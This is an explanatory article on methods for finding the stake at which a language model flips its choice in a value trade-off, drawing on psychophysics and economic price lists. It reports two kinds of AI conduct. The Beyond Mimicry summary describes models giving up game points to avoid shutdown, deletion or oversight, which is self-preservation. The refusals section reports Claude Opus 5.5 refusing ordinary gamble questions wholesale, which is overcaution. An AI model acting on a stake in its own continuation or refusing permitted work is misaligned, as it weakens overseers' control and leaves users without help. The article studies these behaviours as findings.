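# Finding the stakes at which a language model changes its choice: price lists, bisection, titration and staircases

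## What an indifference point is and how it came to be measured

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, regularly get requests in which two things people value conflict, such as a user's comfort and the user's money, or one person's privacy and another's safety. Which one a model favours can depend on how much is at stake. To measure this, researchers pose the same dilemma repeatedly, changing only the amount at stake, and look for the amount at which the model's answer changes.

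Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025), in *Cash or Comfort?*, did this with an everyday case. Each of six models from 2024 and early 2025 acted as the assistant to a user who had just arrived at an appointment. The user could go in as planned or wait 60 minutes for a partial refund, and the model had to accept or decline on the user's behalf, answering only yes or no. The refund ran from €0.10 to €1,000 in 100 steps, and each model received every offer five times. In the curves the researchers fitted to the answers, only Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted €0.50 more often than not. At €3, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3 also accepted, while GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x22B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still declined. At €20, all six accepted.

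The *stake* is the quantity that varies from question to question, here the euros on offer. The *flip* is the change from one option to the other as the stake moves. A model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, so the flip is located at the *indifference point*, the stake at which the model picks each option half the time. For the hour's wait, it was €0.20 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, €0.96 for Llama, €1.82 for DeepSeek, €5.32 for GPT-4o, €7.95 for Mixtral and €11.09 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer models have since replaced all of these, and the prices are only illustrative.

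An indifference point gives an *exchange rate*: the amount of one value that the model treats as worth a given amount of the other. Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated an hour of the user's time as worth €11.09, or about 18 cents a minute. That rate may not hold for longer waits, because an exchange rate applies to the amounts at which it was measured. In the same data, Llama's price for one hour was €0.96, but it also accepted waits of up to five hours for about €1, which is at most about 20 cents an hour for the longest wait.

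Exchange rates can also be calculated less directly. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) used models' choices to fit utilities, which are scores for how strongly a model favours each outcome. They then fitted a curve of utility against quantity for each good and computed how many units of one good equal a given amount of another. By this measure, GPT-4o valued lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China above lives in the United States. The method covers many goods at once, but errors in two fitted curves affect each rate, whereas searching for the point where a model's choice changes needs only one dilemma. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that models rank countries differently depending on the setting they work in, which suggests that exchange rates from either method may also vary with the setting.

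### The choice curve

The *choice curve* plots the probability of choosing the second option, the one that a rising stake favours, against the stake. Researchers usually give it a logistic form:

P(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(x − θ)/s))

Here x is the stake, θ (theta) is the indifference point and s is the *spread*. When x equals θ, the exponent is zero and exp(0) is 1, so P is one half whatever the value of s. The smaller s is, the more sharply P changes as the stake moves away from θ. P is 73% at one spread above θ, 88% at two and 95% at three; the same distances below θ give 27%, 12% and 5%. The stake has to rise by about 4.4 spreads to take P from 10% to 90%.

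Statistical software writes the same curve as 1/(1 + exp(−(β0 + β1x))), with intercept β0 and slope β1. Then θ is −β0/β1, and s is the absolute value of 1/β1. *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (Keeling, Street and colleagues, 2024) used this method to locate switch points. The models played a game in which choosing 3 earned the most points but, according to the prompt, also brought a moment of pain rated from 1 to 10. Each model was tested 50 times at each pain level. The fitted slopes were −2.79 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, −1.61 for GPT-4o and −0.11 for the small Llama 3.1-8b, which correspond to spreads of 0.36, 0.62 and about 9 points of pain. The last spread is nearly as wide as the whole scale, so Llama's choices hardly changed as the pain level rose.

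The formula assumes that the curve crosses one half only once and never reverses direction. Command R+, one of the models in the game, violated this assumption. On a verbal version of the scale, it gave up points as the pain grew worse, then went back to collecting them when the pain was "excruciating". Fitting a logistic curve to answers like these still produces a value for θ, but that value means little.

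### Why the same question can get different answers

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes how each token is chosen. The model computes a score for every possible next token. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one, and the program draws a token at random according to those probabilities. A setting called the temperature, T, divides all the scores before the conversion. In the paper's example, four candidate tokens have scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The top candidate has a probability of 64% at a temperature of 1, 87% at 0.5 and 45% at 2. As T approaches zero, the top candidate's probability approaches 100%, and the random draw no longer affects which token is chosen.

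When a model answers with a single letter, A or B, its preference can be measured by subtracting one letter's score from the other's, as Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) did in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*. At a temperature of 1, and counting only those two letters, the probability of B is the logistic function of B's score minus A's. They tested only Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, but this relationship follows from the softmax and isn't specific to that model.

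It also suggests where the choice curve might come from. Suppose that the gap grows in proportion to the distance of the stake from the indifference point, so that it equals k(x − θ) for some constant k. Dividing by the temperature gives

P(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(x − θ)/T)),

which is the choice curve with s = T/k. Halving the temperature halves the spread and leaves θ where it was. A real model's gap need not follow a straight line over the whole range, though close to θ a straight line is a fair approximation to any smooth curve. Matters are less tidy when the model writes out its reasoning first. Each token it draws becomes part of the text from which it computes the next, so two runs may part ways early and reach the final letter by different arguments.

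Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw but not quite all of the variation. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran four models on single graphics processors alongside varying batches of other prompts. The token probabilities changed slightly from run to run, because the other work on the chip affects the order of the arithmetic and so the rounding. The changes were significant for probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 and much smaller near 0 or 1. This noise, too, therefore affects questions near the indifference point most.

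With so many sources of variation, one might expect gradual curves everywhere. Many recent models instead flip between two adjacent *rungs*, the stake levels at which the experimenter asks. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, offered models a choice between a sure number of tokens (here a play currency) and an even chance of 20 tokens or none. The sure amount went from 5 to 15 in steps of one, with 50 repetitions at each. Human choices in such experiments shift gradually. Most of the frontier models produced something close to a step, although DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 switched gradually in several of the study's other conditions. The run-to-run scatter of the indifference point was 0.002 tokens for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 0.312 for Claude Opus 5. (The paper's text describes Opus 5 as the most stable of the group, which reads its own measure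 backwards, since a larger scatter means less stability.)

Part of the explanation follows from the formula. If the score gap grows steeply with the stake, s is small compared with the distance between rungs. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that the gap might grow steeply because models calculate. A model that works out the gamble's expected value, 10 tokens, and takes whichever option is larger will give the same answer every time. Consistent with this, older models came closer to the expected value when they saw all the amounts together or reasoned in writing, both of which make the calculation easier. A conflict between honesty and kindness has no expected value to compute, so another finding from the same study is more relevant to such dilemmas. Models settled on one rule and kept to it under rewording when a bad outcome triggered a definite consequence, such as the closure of a bridge,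 but their answers drifted when the prompt left open which norm applied.

### Three traditions of measurement

The problem of finding a stake that splits the answers evenly is much older than language models. Gustav Fechner founded psychophysics, the study of how sensations relate to physical stimuli, with a book published in 1860. The field's central quantity is the threshold, usually defined as the weakest light or sound that a person detects half the time. An indifference point has the same definition, with a sum of money in place of the brightness of the light. *Using simulation to disambiguate transducer and noise* recounts that one of Fechner's methods, which counted correct and incorrect answers, is now called the method of constant stimuli. *ISCEV and IPS guideline for the full-field stimulus test (FST)*, a clinical guideline for testing sensitivity to light, lists it with its main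 alternatives, the method of limits and the staircase. With constant stimuli, the examiner shows a series of lights above and below the presumed threshold and draws a curve of how often the patient sees them. In the method of limits, the lights grow steadily stronger or weaker until the answer changes. A staircase moves the strength up and down in response to the answers.

Leibo, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues (2018) brought staircases to artificial agents with *Psychlab*, a simulated laboratory in which a game-playing program looked at shapes on a virtual screen. They argued for measuring thresholds because a threshold is in the units of the task, so anyone can act on it directly, which is not true of an average reward. That is also a reason to prefer an indifference point in euros to a general score for how much a model "cares" about comfort.

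Experimental economists developed the *price list*, a list of choices fixed in advance. An online demonstration, *Eliciting a Value*, has the reader choose between a cheeseburger and a series of rising cash amounts, and name the amount at which they would switch to the cash. The experimenter then draws one row at random and gives the person whatever they chose in it, so it is in their interest to answer truthfully. Someone who values the burger at $5 but claims $10 will, if the $8.20 row comes up, get the burger when they would have preferred the cash. Studies of risk use the same format with lotteries, most famously one by Charles Holt and Susan Laury. Experiments on language models generally use the list without the payment.

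The practice of adjusting an offer until the subject values it the same as the alternative comes from research on delayed rewards. The subject, human or animal, chooses between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. If the subject takes the early reward, the experimenter makes it smaller for the next choice; if not, the experimenter makes it larger. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) gave Qwen3 choices of this kind, but as a fixed list. The model named row 5 as its switching point on one occasion and row 4 on another. One would expect a shift of one row if the model's probability of choosing each option changes gradually across the rows.

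### A simulated respondent

A real model's indifference point is unknown, so it is hard to tell how far a method has missed it. We can measure the error with a simulated respondent, whose indifference point we choose. Suppose a user has told a model a secret, and keeping it will let harm come to N people, where N ranges from 1 to 10,000. The first option is to keep the secret, and the second is to reveal it and prevent the harm. Because N varies so widely, the stake is its logarithm, x = log10 N, which runs from 0 to 4 and rises by one each time N grows tenfold. The respondent follows the logistic curve with θ = 2.3, or about 200 people, and s = 0.1. These values are invented for the calculation and were not measured in any model.

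| People harmed (N) | x | Probability of breaking the confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | about 2 in a million |
| 100 | 2.00 | 5% |
| 150 | 2.18 | 22% |
| 200 | 2.30 | 50% |
| 250 | 2.40 | 73% |
| 400 | 2.60 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 3.00 | 99.9% |

The exchange rate is one confidence for the safety of about 200 people. The probability climbs from 10% to 90% between roughly 120 and 330 people. How sharp that change looks depends on which numbers the experimenter tests. An experimenter who asks only at 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 will nearly always see a clean switch between 100 and 1,000, while one who asks at 150, 200 and 250 will see the same respondent give inconsistent answers. The respondent's answer depends only on N, so including any effect of earlier questions in a calculation requires a further assumption.

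### What separates one method from another

Every method for finding θ uses *queries*, or single questions put to the model, and each query takes time and costs money. Cedro and colleagues collected five answers at each of 100 refunds, which took 500 queries for one model and one length of wait. Mikaelson and colleagues used a gamble that took 550 queries for each version of the prompt. A method that chooses each question based on the previous answer may need far fewer.

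Methods also differ in how earlier questions influence later ones. If all the questions are in one conversation, the previous stakes and answers are part of the model's input, and it may try to be consistent with them or treat the range of stakes as a hint. Mikaelson and colleagues presented each question as a separate decision, with no sign of the others, so that the range could not act as a reference. A *fresh context*, a new conversation for every question, removes this influence, but the next stake may still depend on earlier answers.

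The remaining standard is precision, or how narrowly a method locates θ. Unanimous answers on either side of a gap show only that the flip is somewhere inside it. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate in one condition was 9.50 tokens, with a 95% interval from 9.02 to 9.98, almost the full distance between two rungs. When the flip is gradual, precision depends on how many questions fall near θ. Asking the simulated respondent the 10-person question a thousand times would almost certainly produce identical answers, which would be consistent with an indifference point anywhere from a few dozen people to the top of the range. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) concentrated its gambles near indifference for this reason, and kept some easy ones as a check on attention.

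## Setting up the dilemma and checking that the model flips at all

Every search method assumes that the model chooses one option when little is at stake and the other when a lot is. Some models do not, and most procedures will still produce a number for them. The experimenter therefore has to write a dilemma in which the model could flip, then use about a dozen questions to check that it does before starting the search.

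### Which value to vary, and on what scale

The experimenter holds one of the two values fixed and varies the amount of the other, usually the one that comes in countable units. In the dilemma about the secret, the number of people harmed can run from 1 to 10,000, but confidentiality has no unit. So the experimenter describes the secret in the same words every time and changes only the number of people harmed.

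Results are hard to interpret when the scale has no unit. Keeling and colleagues ran their points game with numbers and also with eight verbal levels of intensity. When the game offered pleasure in exchange for a point, Command R+ accepted "extremely mild" pleasure in 8 of 50 runs, "very mild" pleasure in 4 and "mild" pleasure in none. Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, suspected that the word "extremely" misleads models, and used ranks from 0 to 10 for threats such as shutdown or a restriction of the model's capabilities. Ranks make the order clear, but they have no unit either, so GPT-4o's switching point of 6.30 for capability restriction is hard to turn into an exchange rate.

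Even a proper unit can affect the answer. Mikaelson and colleagues offered the same gambles in dollars and in tokens in their 2026 risk benchmark. The unit made no detectable difference for six of the eight models they could compare, but Llama 4 Maverick and Kimi K3 were more cautious with dollars.

The stake can rise in equal steps (a linear scale) or by equal multiples (a logarithmic one). Equal steps suit a narrow range, such as 5 to 15 tokens, but over several powers of ten they waste most of the questions. If eleven rungs are evenly spaced from 1 to 10,000 people, the second is at about 1,000. The simulated respondent, which flips near 200, would switch its answer between the first two rungs and give the same answer at the other nine. With equal ratios, the eleven rungs are at about 1, 3, 6, 16, 40, 100, 251, 631 and so on, so the flip falls between 100 and 251. Using a logarithmic scale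 assumes that going from 100 to 200 people affects the model's choice as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000.

The end points should be far enough apart that the same answer at both would be surprising. They should also be believable. A model may treat a refund of a million euros for an hour's wait as a trick question, and its answer then has little to do with the value of time.

A stake of zero can't be placed on a logarithmic scale, but it makes a good control. A model that breaks the confidence when doing so would save nobody has probably misread the question. *Beyond Mimicry* included a rank of 0, meaning no threat at all, and it exposed two kinds of false threshold. Claude Opus 4.1 took the points when there was no threat of deletion and gave them up at every rank from 1 to 10. Its fitted switching point, 0.50, is just the midpoint between "absent" and "lowest level", so the model reacted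 to the presence of the threat and not to its size. When the threat was shutdown, GPT-4o's fitted curve gives only about a one in ten chance of taking the points even at rank 0, which suggests that the mention of shutdown was enough to stop it from taking them. The low end of the search should therefore be the smallest stake above zero.

### The answer format

Most experimenters ask the model for a single letter or digit, which a program can read. Keeling and colleagues had a person read any reply that contained more than one digit. In those replies, the model always discussed the options before picking one or refusing.

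The answer format can change the model's choice. In the 2026 benchmark, switching between multiple choice, free text and a structured data format moved Claude Opus 5's indifference point by up to 0.43 tokens but did not move Gemini 3.8 Flash's. Asking for reasoning first can have a much larger effect. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran twelve small open-weight models through classic economic games. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where two players each decide whether to cooperate or to exploit the other, an instruction to reason step by step lowered Qwen3-8B's cooperation rate by 99 percentage points. The experimenter has to keep the same format for the whole search.

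The wording of the options matters too. Mikaelson and colleagues rewrote their scenarios so that neither option was the existing arrangement, because both people and language models tend to favour the status quo.

The program also needs a rule for replies it cannot read, and that rule should never fill in a default choice. In another of Bin Tareaf's games, agents had to settle on a shared name from a list. The software replaced unreadable replies with the first name, and every agent saw the list in the same order. Several models appeared to agree immediately. When each agent got its own shuffled list and unreadable replies became random names, five of those models needed 75 to 129 interactions to reach a convention instead of 50. The experiment changed the order and the default together, so their separate effects are unknown, but either a fixed order or a fixed default could make models appear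 to have a preference they do not have.

### Whether to allow "neither"

A question with only two options forces a model to choose even when it has no preference. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, two at a time. In one version the model had to pick a value, and in the other it could also answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends". When these neutral answers were available, models chose one of them in between 48% and 100% of the abstract comparisons. Much of the apparent ranking of values under forced choice may therefore come from comparisons where the model would have given a neutral answer if it could.

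The researchers also put the values into concrete dilemmas and compared each model's ranking from the dilemmas with its ranking from the abstract questions. When both formats forced a choice, the rank correlation for Llama 3.1 405B was about 0.2. It rose to about 0.7 when only the abstract questions allowed neutral answers, which removed the weak comparisons. When the dilemmas allowed neutral answers as well, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models. Some models then chose a side so rarely that there were too few choices to rank 16 values.

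A search for an indifference point faces the same difficulty, because in most methods each answer determines whether to raise or lower the stake, and "depends" doesn't settle which. Forced choice is therefore the sensible default for the search, but it hides how wide a range of stakes the model is undecided over, which ought to be reported with an exchange rate. Suppose two models both flip at 200 people. One might have a firm view at 150 and at 250, while the other might flip just as sharply when forced but answer "depends" anywhere between 20 and 2,000 if allowed. An experimenter couldn't distinguish them by the spread of the choice curve, but could do so by completing the search with two options and then repeating the question at a few stakes with a neutral answer added.

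### The end-point test

To run the test, the experimenter asks the question six times at the lowest stake and six times at the highest, using a fresh context each time and reversing the order of the options in half of the questions at each stake. The search goes ahead only if at least five of the six answers at the lowest stake favour the first option and at least five of the six at the highest favour the second.

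These numbers are a compromise between asking few questions and making few errors. A model that answers at random passes about 1% of the time, and one that gives the expected answer 95% of the time at each end passes about 94% of the time. Asking three questions at each end and requiring a simple majority would halve the number of questions, but a model that answers at random would then pass a quarter of the time.

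The simulated respondent passes almost every time when the range runs from 1 to 10,000 people. With a range of 150 to 250 it would pass only 29% of the time, even though its indifference point lies inside that range, so a failure may mean that the range is too narrow. If the answers are clear at one end and mixed at the other, the range probably stops too early on the mixed side, and the experimenter should move that end outwards and ask again.

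The test can also miss a flip that reverses at higher stakes, as Command R+'s did on the verbal pain scale. The model took the points in 86% of runs at the mildest level and in 98% at the worst, so the test would show no flip. Whenever the model makes the same choice at both ends, a few more questions at one or two stakes in the middle are worth asking.

### How often there is no flip to find

Keeling and colleagues ran one version of their game with pain attached to choosing 3 and another with pleasure attached to choosing 2. Without pain or pleasure, each of the nine models chose 3 in all 50 runs, so they understood the game. The pain version shows most of the possible outcomes. The table gives, for six of the models, the number of runs out of 50 in which each still chose 3 at various levels of pain.

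| Model | Pain 1 | Pain 3 | Pain 5 | Pain 7 | Pain 10 | Indifference point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50 | 15 | 2 | 0 | 0 | between 2 and 3 |
| GPT-4o | 48 | 20 | 1 | 1 | 0 | between 2 and 3 |
| Command R+ | 49 | 49 | 43 | 17 | 0 | between 5 and 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | below 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 50 | 50 | 50 | 48 | 34 | above 10 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | below 1, if it exists |

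Across the four versions of the game (pain or pleasure, numbers or words), four of the nine models switched their choice past a threshold at least once: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Command R+. Only Command R+ did so in all four versions. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 never did. In every run, Gemini avoided pain and ignored pleasure, whatever the intensity. The researchers suspect that safety training taught it to avoid anything described as painful, which could hide any sensitivity to how intense the pain is. These models are old, so their exact thresholds no longer matter much, but newer models show the same patterns.

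The last three rows of the table are *censored results*, meaning we know only that the indifference point lies beyond the tested range. Llama 3.1 405B is the easiest to misread. Its willingness to take the points fell as the pain increased, with a statistically significant slope, yet it still took them in 34 of 50 runs at the worst level. A significant slope shows that the stake affects the model's choices, but not that its majority choice ever flips.

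*Beyond Mimicry* used the same points game with eight models, among them GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and six trade-offs: less computing power, restricted capabilities, shutdown, deletion, human oversight and free time for the model. Each combination took 550 separate calls. Of the 48 combinations, 23 showed a significant relation between intensity and choice, and only 15 had a flip inside the tested range. (The paper's own list of switching points appears to contain 16.) The fitting formula still gave switching points for combinations without a flip in the range. GPT-5's switching point for shutdown came out at 12.32 on a scale that stops at 10, and GPT-4o's at −5.56 on a scale that starts at 0. On the fitted curve, GPT-5 took the points about two times in three even at rank 10. Its answers support only "above 10", since the exact figure depends on the curve keeping its shape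 beyond the tested range.

A flip inside the range is not always reliable either. Claude Sonnet 4.5's choices about oversight ranged from always taking the points to never taking them, with a fitted switching point of 3.83, but they did not change steadily with the rank. The study classed this pattern as unstable, as it did 45.8% of all combinations.

Mikaelson and colleagues built checks of this sort into their 2026 benchmark. They discarded a result if the model's preference reversed between neighbouring rungs by more than chance would explain, if the estimate fell at either end of the range, or if the model got an obvious question wrong at one of the ends. They compared seven pairs of older and newer models from the same families, with 21 tasks per model. The older models failed the checks on 16 of their 147 results, and the newer models on 6 of 147. These results are for gambles, and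 the failure rates may not hold for dilemmas that have no expected value to calculate.

Discarding censored results removes the most one-sided preferences, so an average over the remaining dilemmas makes a model look more moderate than it is. Reporting the censored results as "below 1" or "above 10,000" next to the average avoids this.

If larger stakes are still believable, the experimenter can also extend the range once and repeat the test. This will not work on a scale that ends at "the worst pain imaginable". No finite range can distinguish a model that would change its choice only at very high stakes from one that would never change it.

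### Whether the threshold moves with the payoffs

A model can pass the end-point test and still have a threshold that is weak evidence of its values, because it learned the number from its training data. Bin Tareaf tested for this with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide 100 points, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. In the usual version, rejection leaves the responder with nothing, yet people often turn down offers below about a third. In the altered version, the responder receives 40 points for rejecting. A responder who wants as many points as possible should reject every offer below 40.

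Ordinarily the model also makes the offers in this game, and most models never proposed an amount between 30 and 40, where the learned rule and the payoffs lead to different choices. So Bin Tareaf presented fixed offers of 10, 20, 25, 30, 33, 37, 40, 45 and 50 points, with twenty games at each, under both sets of payoffs.

Only one of the twelve models, a small version of DeepSeek's R1 and the only one trained to reason, set its threshold to match the 40 points it could get by rejecting an offer. It rejected offers of 10 to 37 in more than 95% of games and accepted 40 and above. Two models moved their threshold part of the way (Qwen3-14B, for example, went from 25 to 33), and two moved it in the wrong direction. Three had no threshold in the altered game, and one of these, Qwen3-8B, accepted 10 points when it could have had 40 by rejecting. Qwen3-32B, perhaps the most telling case, had no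 threshold in the usual game but acquired one at 30 in the altered game, close to the human figure. It rejected 30 but accepted 33 and 37, which left it 7 and 3 points worse off than if it had rejected them.

All twelve models were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, so the proportions are weak evidence about today's leading models, and a single model is weak evidence that reasoning helps. The same test can still be applied to any dilemma. After finding an indifference point, the experimenter changes the value that was fixed and measures again. If a model would reveal a trivial secret to protect 200 people, it should need more than 200 before it reveals a grave one. If the answer is 200 both times, the model is probably defaulting to that number rather than weighing the secret against the people. Llama 3.3 70B's price for waiting looks suspicious by this standard because it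 hardly rose between one hour and five.

### Refusals

Some models decline to choose. Claude Opus 5.5 refused so often in the 2026 benchmark that Mikaelson and colleagues left it out of their main analysis. It refused every call in which it would gamble with its own tokens and 69% of those in which it would gamble on a human's behalf. In the realistic scenarios, it refused 70% of calls about AI systems and 33% of calls about human affairs. It refused up to a third of calls even when the gamble had no story attached. Given the same prompts, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 refused none of roughly 18,000 calls each.

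In one task, Opus 5.5 had to choose how many decisions an AI system should make without human review. It refused on 89% of calls when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option came first. The decision was identical in both orders, so the refusals seem to be reactions to the wording. They came from a safety filter that does not output reasons, and the researchers could not trace the cause.

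Counting such refusals as choices can make a model appear to have a preference it never expressed. Suppose that, at some stake in this task, the model either chooses the gamble or refuses to answer. If the experimenter counts each refusal as a vote for the sure option, the model appears to prefer that option 89% of the time in one order and 1% in the other. The average is 45%, which looks like near-indifference, although the model never chose the sure option. The paper's introduction comes close to this mistake when it describes Opus 5.5 as more risk-averse and points to its refusals.

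Keeling and colleagues counted refusals, along with every choice other than 3, as giving up the points. On the verbal pleasure scale, Claude 3 Opus never chose the pleasure. It took the points every time up to "moderate" pleasure, then refused in 39 of 50 runs at "intense", 48 at "very intense" and all 50 at "extremely intense", with some replies mentioning addiction. The regression still showed a strongly significant effect of pleasure on its choices. The researchers did not list this result as a trade-off, but anyone who read the switching point off the fitted curve would have assigned a points value to pleasure for a model that never chose it.

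Excluding refusals is safer only if they are rare and unrelated to the stake. For Claude 3 Opus, excluding them would leave two answers at "very intense" and none at the next level. The results table therefore needs a separate column for the refusal rate, broken down by stake and option order. If refusals are common at either end of the stake range, rewording the dilemma is a better use of queries than starting a search.

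### What to do after the test

| Result of the end-point test | What it may mean | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Flip: the first option at the low end, the second at the high end | There is an indifference point in the range. | Start the search. Afterwards, change the fixed value and check that the point moves. |
| No flip: the same option at both ends | The result is censored, or the choice flips and flips back. | Ask at one or two stakes in the middle. If the answer is still the same, widen the range once, or report "above" or "below" the range. |
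| Noisy everywhere: mixed answers at both ends | The model has no stable preference, follows the order of the options, or misreads the question. | Compare the two option orders and ask at a stake of zero. If rewording does not help, report that there is no indifference point. |
| Refusal: many calls without a choice | The wording or a safety filter prevents an answer. | Reword the dilemma and repeat the test. Report the refusal rate, and do not count refusals as choices. |

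## Running a fixed price list

After a model passes the end-point test, a price list is the simplest way to find its indifference point. The questions don't depend on earlier answers, so a program can send them all at once, and one stray answer doesn't change which questions the model gets. The disadvantage is that a price list takes many queries, most of them at stakes far from the indifference point.

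### Ten rows and an interval

The best-known price list measures how much people dislike risk. In *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, Holt and Laury (2002) gave their subjects ten rows, each with a choice between a safe lottery and a risky one. The safe lottery paid either $2.00 or $1.60, and the risky one paid either $3.85 or $0.10. In each row, both lotteries had the same chance of paying their larger prize. That chance rose in steps of 10 percentage points, from 10% in row 1 to 100% in row 10.

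In row 1, the safe lottery pays $1.17 more on average. This advantage shrinks with every row, and from row 5 onwards the risky lottery pays more on average. Someone who wants the highest average payment therefore takes the safe lottery in rows 1 to 4 and the risky one after that. Someone who dislikes risk stays with the safe lottery longer, and the row in which they switch indicates how much they dislike risk. Most subjects were risk-averse, even with prizes of a few dollars.

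Turning the row into a number requires an assumption about how people value money. A common one is that an amount x has the value

u(x) = x^(1−r) / (1−r),

where r, which can be any number except 1, is the person's risk aversion. Someone with an r of zero goes by the average payment alone. In each row, there is one value of r that makes the two lotteries equally attractive. It is 0.41 in row 6 and 0.68 in row 7, so a person who takes the safe lottery in row 6 and the risky one in row 7 has an r between those figures. The ranges below follow *Measuring Risk Aversion Model Independently*.

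| Last row with the safe choice | Chance of the larger prize in that row | Average lead of the safe lottery | Risk aversion r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40% | $0.16 | −0.15 to 0.15 |
| 5 | 50% | −$0.18 | 0.15 to 0.41 |
| 6 | 60% | −$0.51 | 0.41 to 0.68 |
| 7 | 70% | −$0.85 | 0.68 to 0.97 |
| 8 | 80% | −$1.18 | 0.97 to 1.37 |
| 9 | 90% | −$1.52 | above 1.37 |

Row 10 is a check, because both of its lotteries pay their larger prize for certain. Anyone who chooses $2.00 over $3.85 has made a mistake.

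The result is a range because the list has no question between a 60% and a 70% chance, and repeating the same ten rows would not add one. Jack, McDermott and Sautmann (2022) point out in *Multiple Price Lists for Willingness to Pay Elicitation* that even people who never make a mistake reveal only the highest price at which they buy and the lowest at which they refuse. Researchers who report a single figure, often the midpoint, assume where in the range the true value lies. The ranges in the table also differ in width, from 0.26 to 0.40, although the rows are evenly spaced, because equal steps in the stake are not always equal steps in the quantity the experimenter wants to know.

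### One switch, then a finer list

In 2006, the economists Steffen Andersen, Glenn Harrison, Morten Lau and Elisabet Rutström examined a version of the format that asks only for the row where a person switches and fills in the other rows automatically. *Eliciting Risk Preferences*, an online demonstration, works this way. Every row offers a choice between $5 for sure and a lottery, and the reader types the chance of winning at which they would switch to the lottery.

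The other change was to add a second list inside the gap where the person switched. If someone switched between 60% and 70%, the second list would cover 61%, 62% and so on. The two lists together locate the switch to within one percentage point in nineteen questions, while a single list would need about a hundred.

Jack and colleagues object to both changes. They argue that asking for a single switch may leave people just as prone to error, but the experimenter no longer sees the errors and mistakes them for differences in taste. With a second list, an early wrong answer can make the final error larger.

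Suppose the simulated respondent's indifference point is at 200 people, and the first list has nine rungs, at 1, 3, 10, 32, 100, 316, 1,000, 3,162 and 10,000 people. If the experimenter asks about each rung once, the respondent's answers point to the correct gap, from 100 to 316, only 84% of the time. In 11% of cases, the respondent keeps the secret at 316 and reveals it at 1,000. The second list then runs from 316 to 1,000, so the estimate cannot be 200, whatever the respondent answers. If the experimenter asks the first list five times and uses the majority answer at each rung, this error happens only about 1% of the time.

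### Several switches, or none

People often do not switch exactly once. Jack and colleagues cite a survey of 54 published risk studies in which 17.1% of observations were inconsistent, meaning that the subject switched back and forth or chose a plainly worse option. In one experiment they cite, people with weak mathematical skills made inconsistent choices about four times as often as the others. Among American energy customers who filled in a list by post, only 2.4% of choices were inconsistent. Across the studies they reviewed, the share of people who never switched ranged from 1 or 2% to 74%.

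Someone who never switches may have a strong preference, or may be ticking the same box in every row. In one study, researchers could tell the difference because they were selling a card exchangeable for 1,400 Ugandan shillings in cash. Everyone should buy the card below that price and nobody should buy it above, so anyone who gave the same answer in every row had made a mistake. A moral dilemma rarely has such a right answer, although the question at a stake of zero comes close.

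Jack and colleagues find fault with most of the usual remedies:

- Some researchers end the list at the first switch. Any slip then counts as the final answer, and people who want to finish early have a reason to switch.
- Others drop everyone who was inconsistent, which may leave an unrepresentative sample.
- Others keep only the first and last switch and treat everything between them as the range, which throws away the answers in the middle.

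Prompting people to review their answers reduced these errors in one study. In another, multiple switching almost disappeared when the researchers repeated each choice four times and explained what it meant for the person's take-home pay.

They propose presenting the rows in rising order to some people and in falling order to others, varying which option comes first, and fitting all the answers with a statistical model that allows for errors. In their data from Cape Town, the order of the rows changed the measured prices considerably, while the order of the two options hardly mattered. They use the model for group averages and caution against calculating a price for each person, because one pass through a list contains too much error. This is less of a problem with a language model, since the experimenter can give it the same list 50 times, each time in a fresh context.

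### Price lists for language models

Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus?*, gave price lists to nine models, including GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2. Each prompt described a gamble and seven sure amounts, and the model had to accept or reject every amount in a single reply. Each model answered each of the 56 versions of the game 100 times. A reply counted as consistent if the highest amount the model rejected was below the lowest it accepted. The researchers required more than 80% of a model's replies to be consistent, and only GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo passed.

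In a second game, the models chose between a sum now and $1,000 later. Four of them preferred nothing now to money later, an error that an obvious question at the end of a list can catch. These failures are in the past, but the spacing of the sure amounts is still instructive. One gamble carried a 10% chance of losing $50 and a 90% chance of losing $100, for an average loss of $95. The sure losses offered as alternatives were $50, $52.60, $56.41, $62.01, $70.23, $82.29 and $100. A model that goes by the average would accept the sure loss of $82.29 and reject the one of $100, so its answers locate the indifference point only within a gap of nearly $18. The amounts were closest together near $50, where such a model would clearly accept the sure loss.

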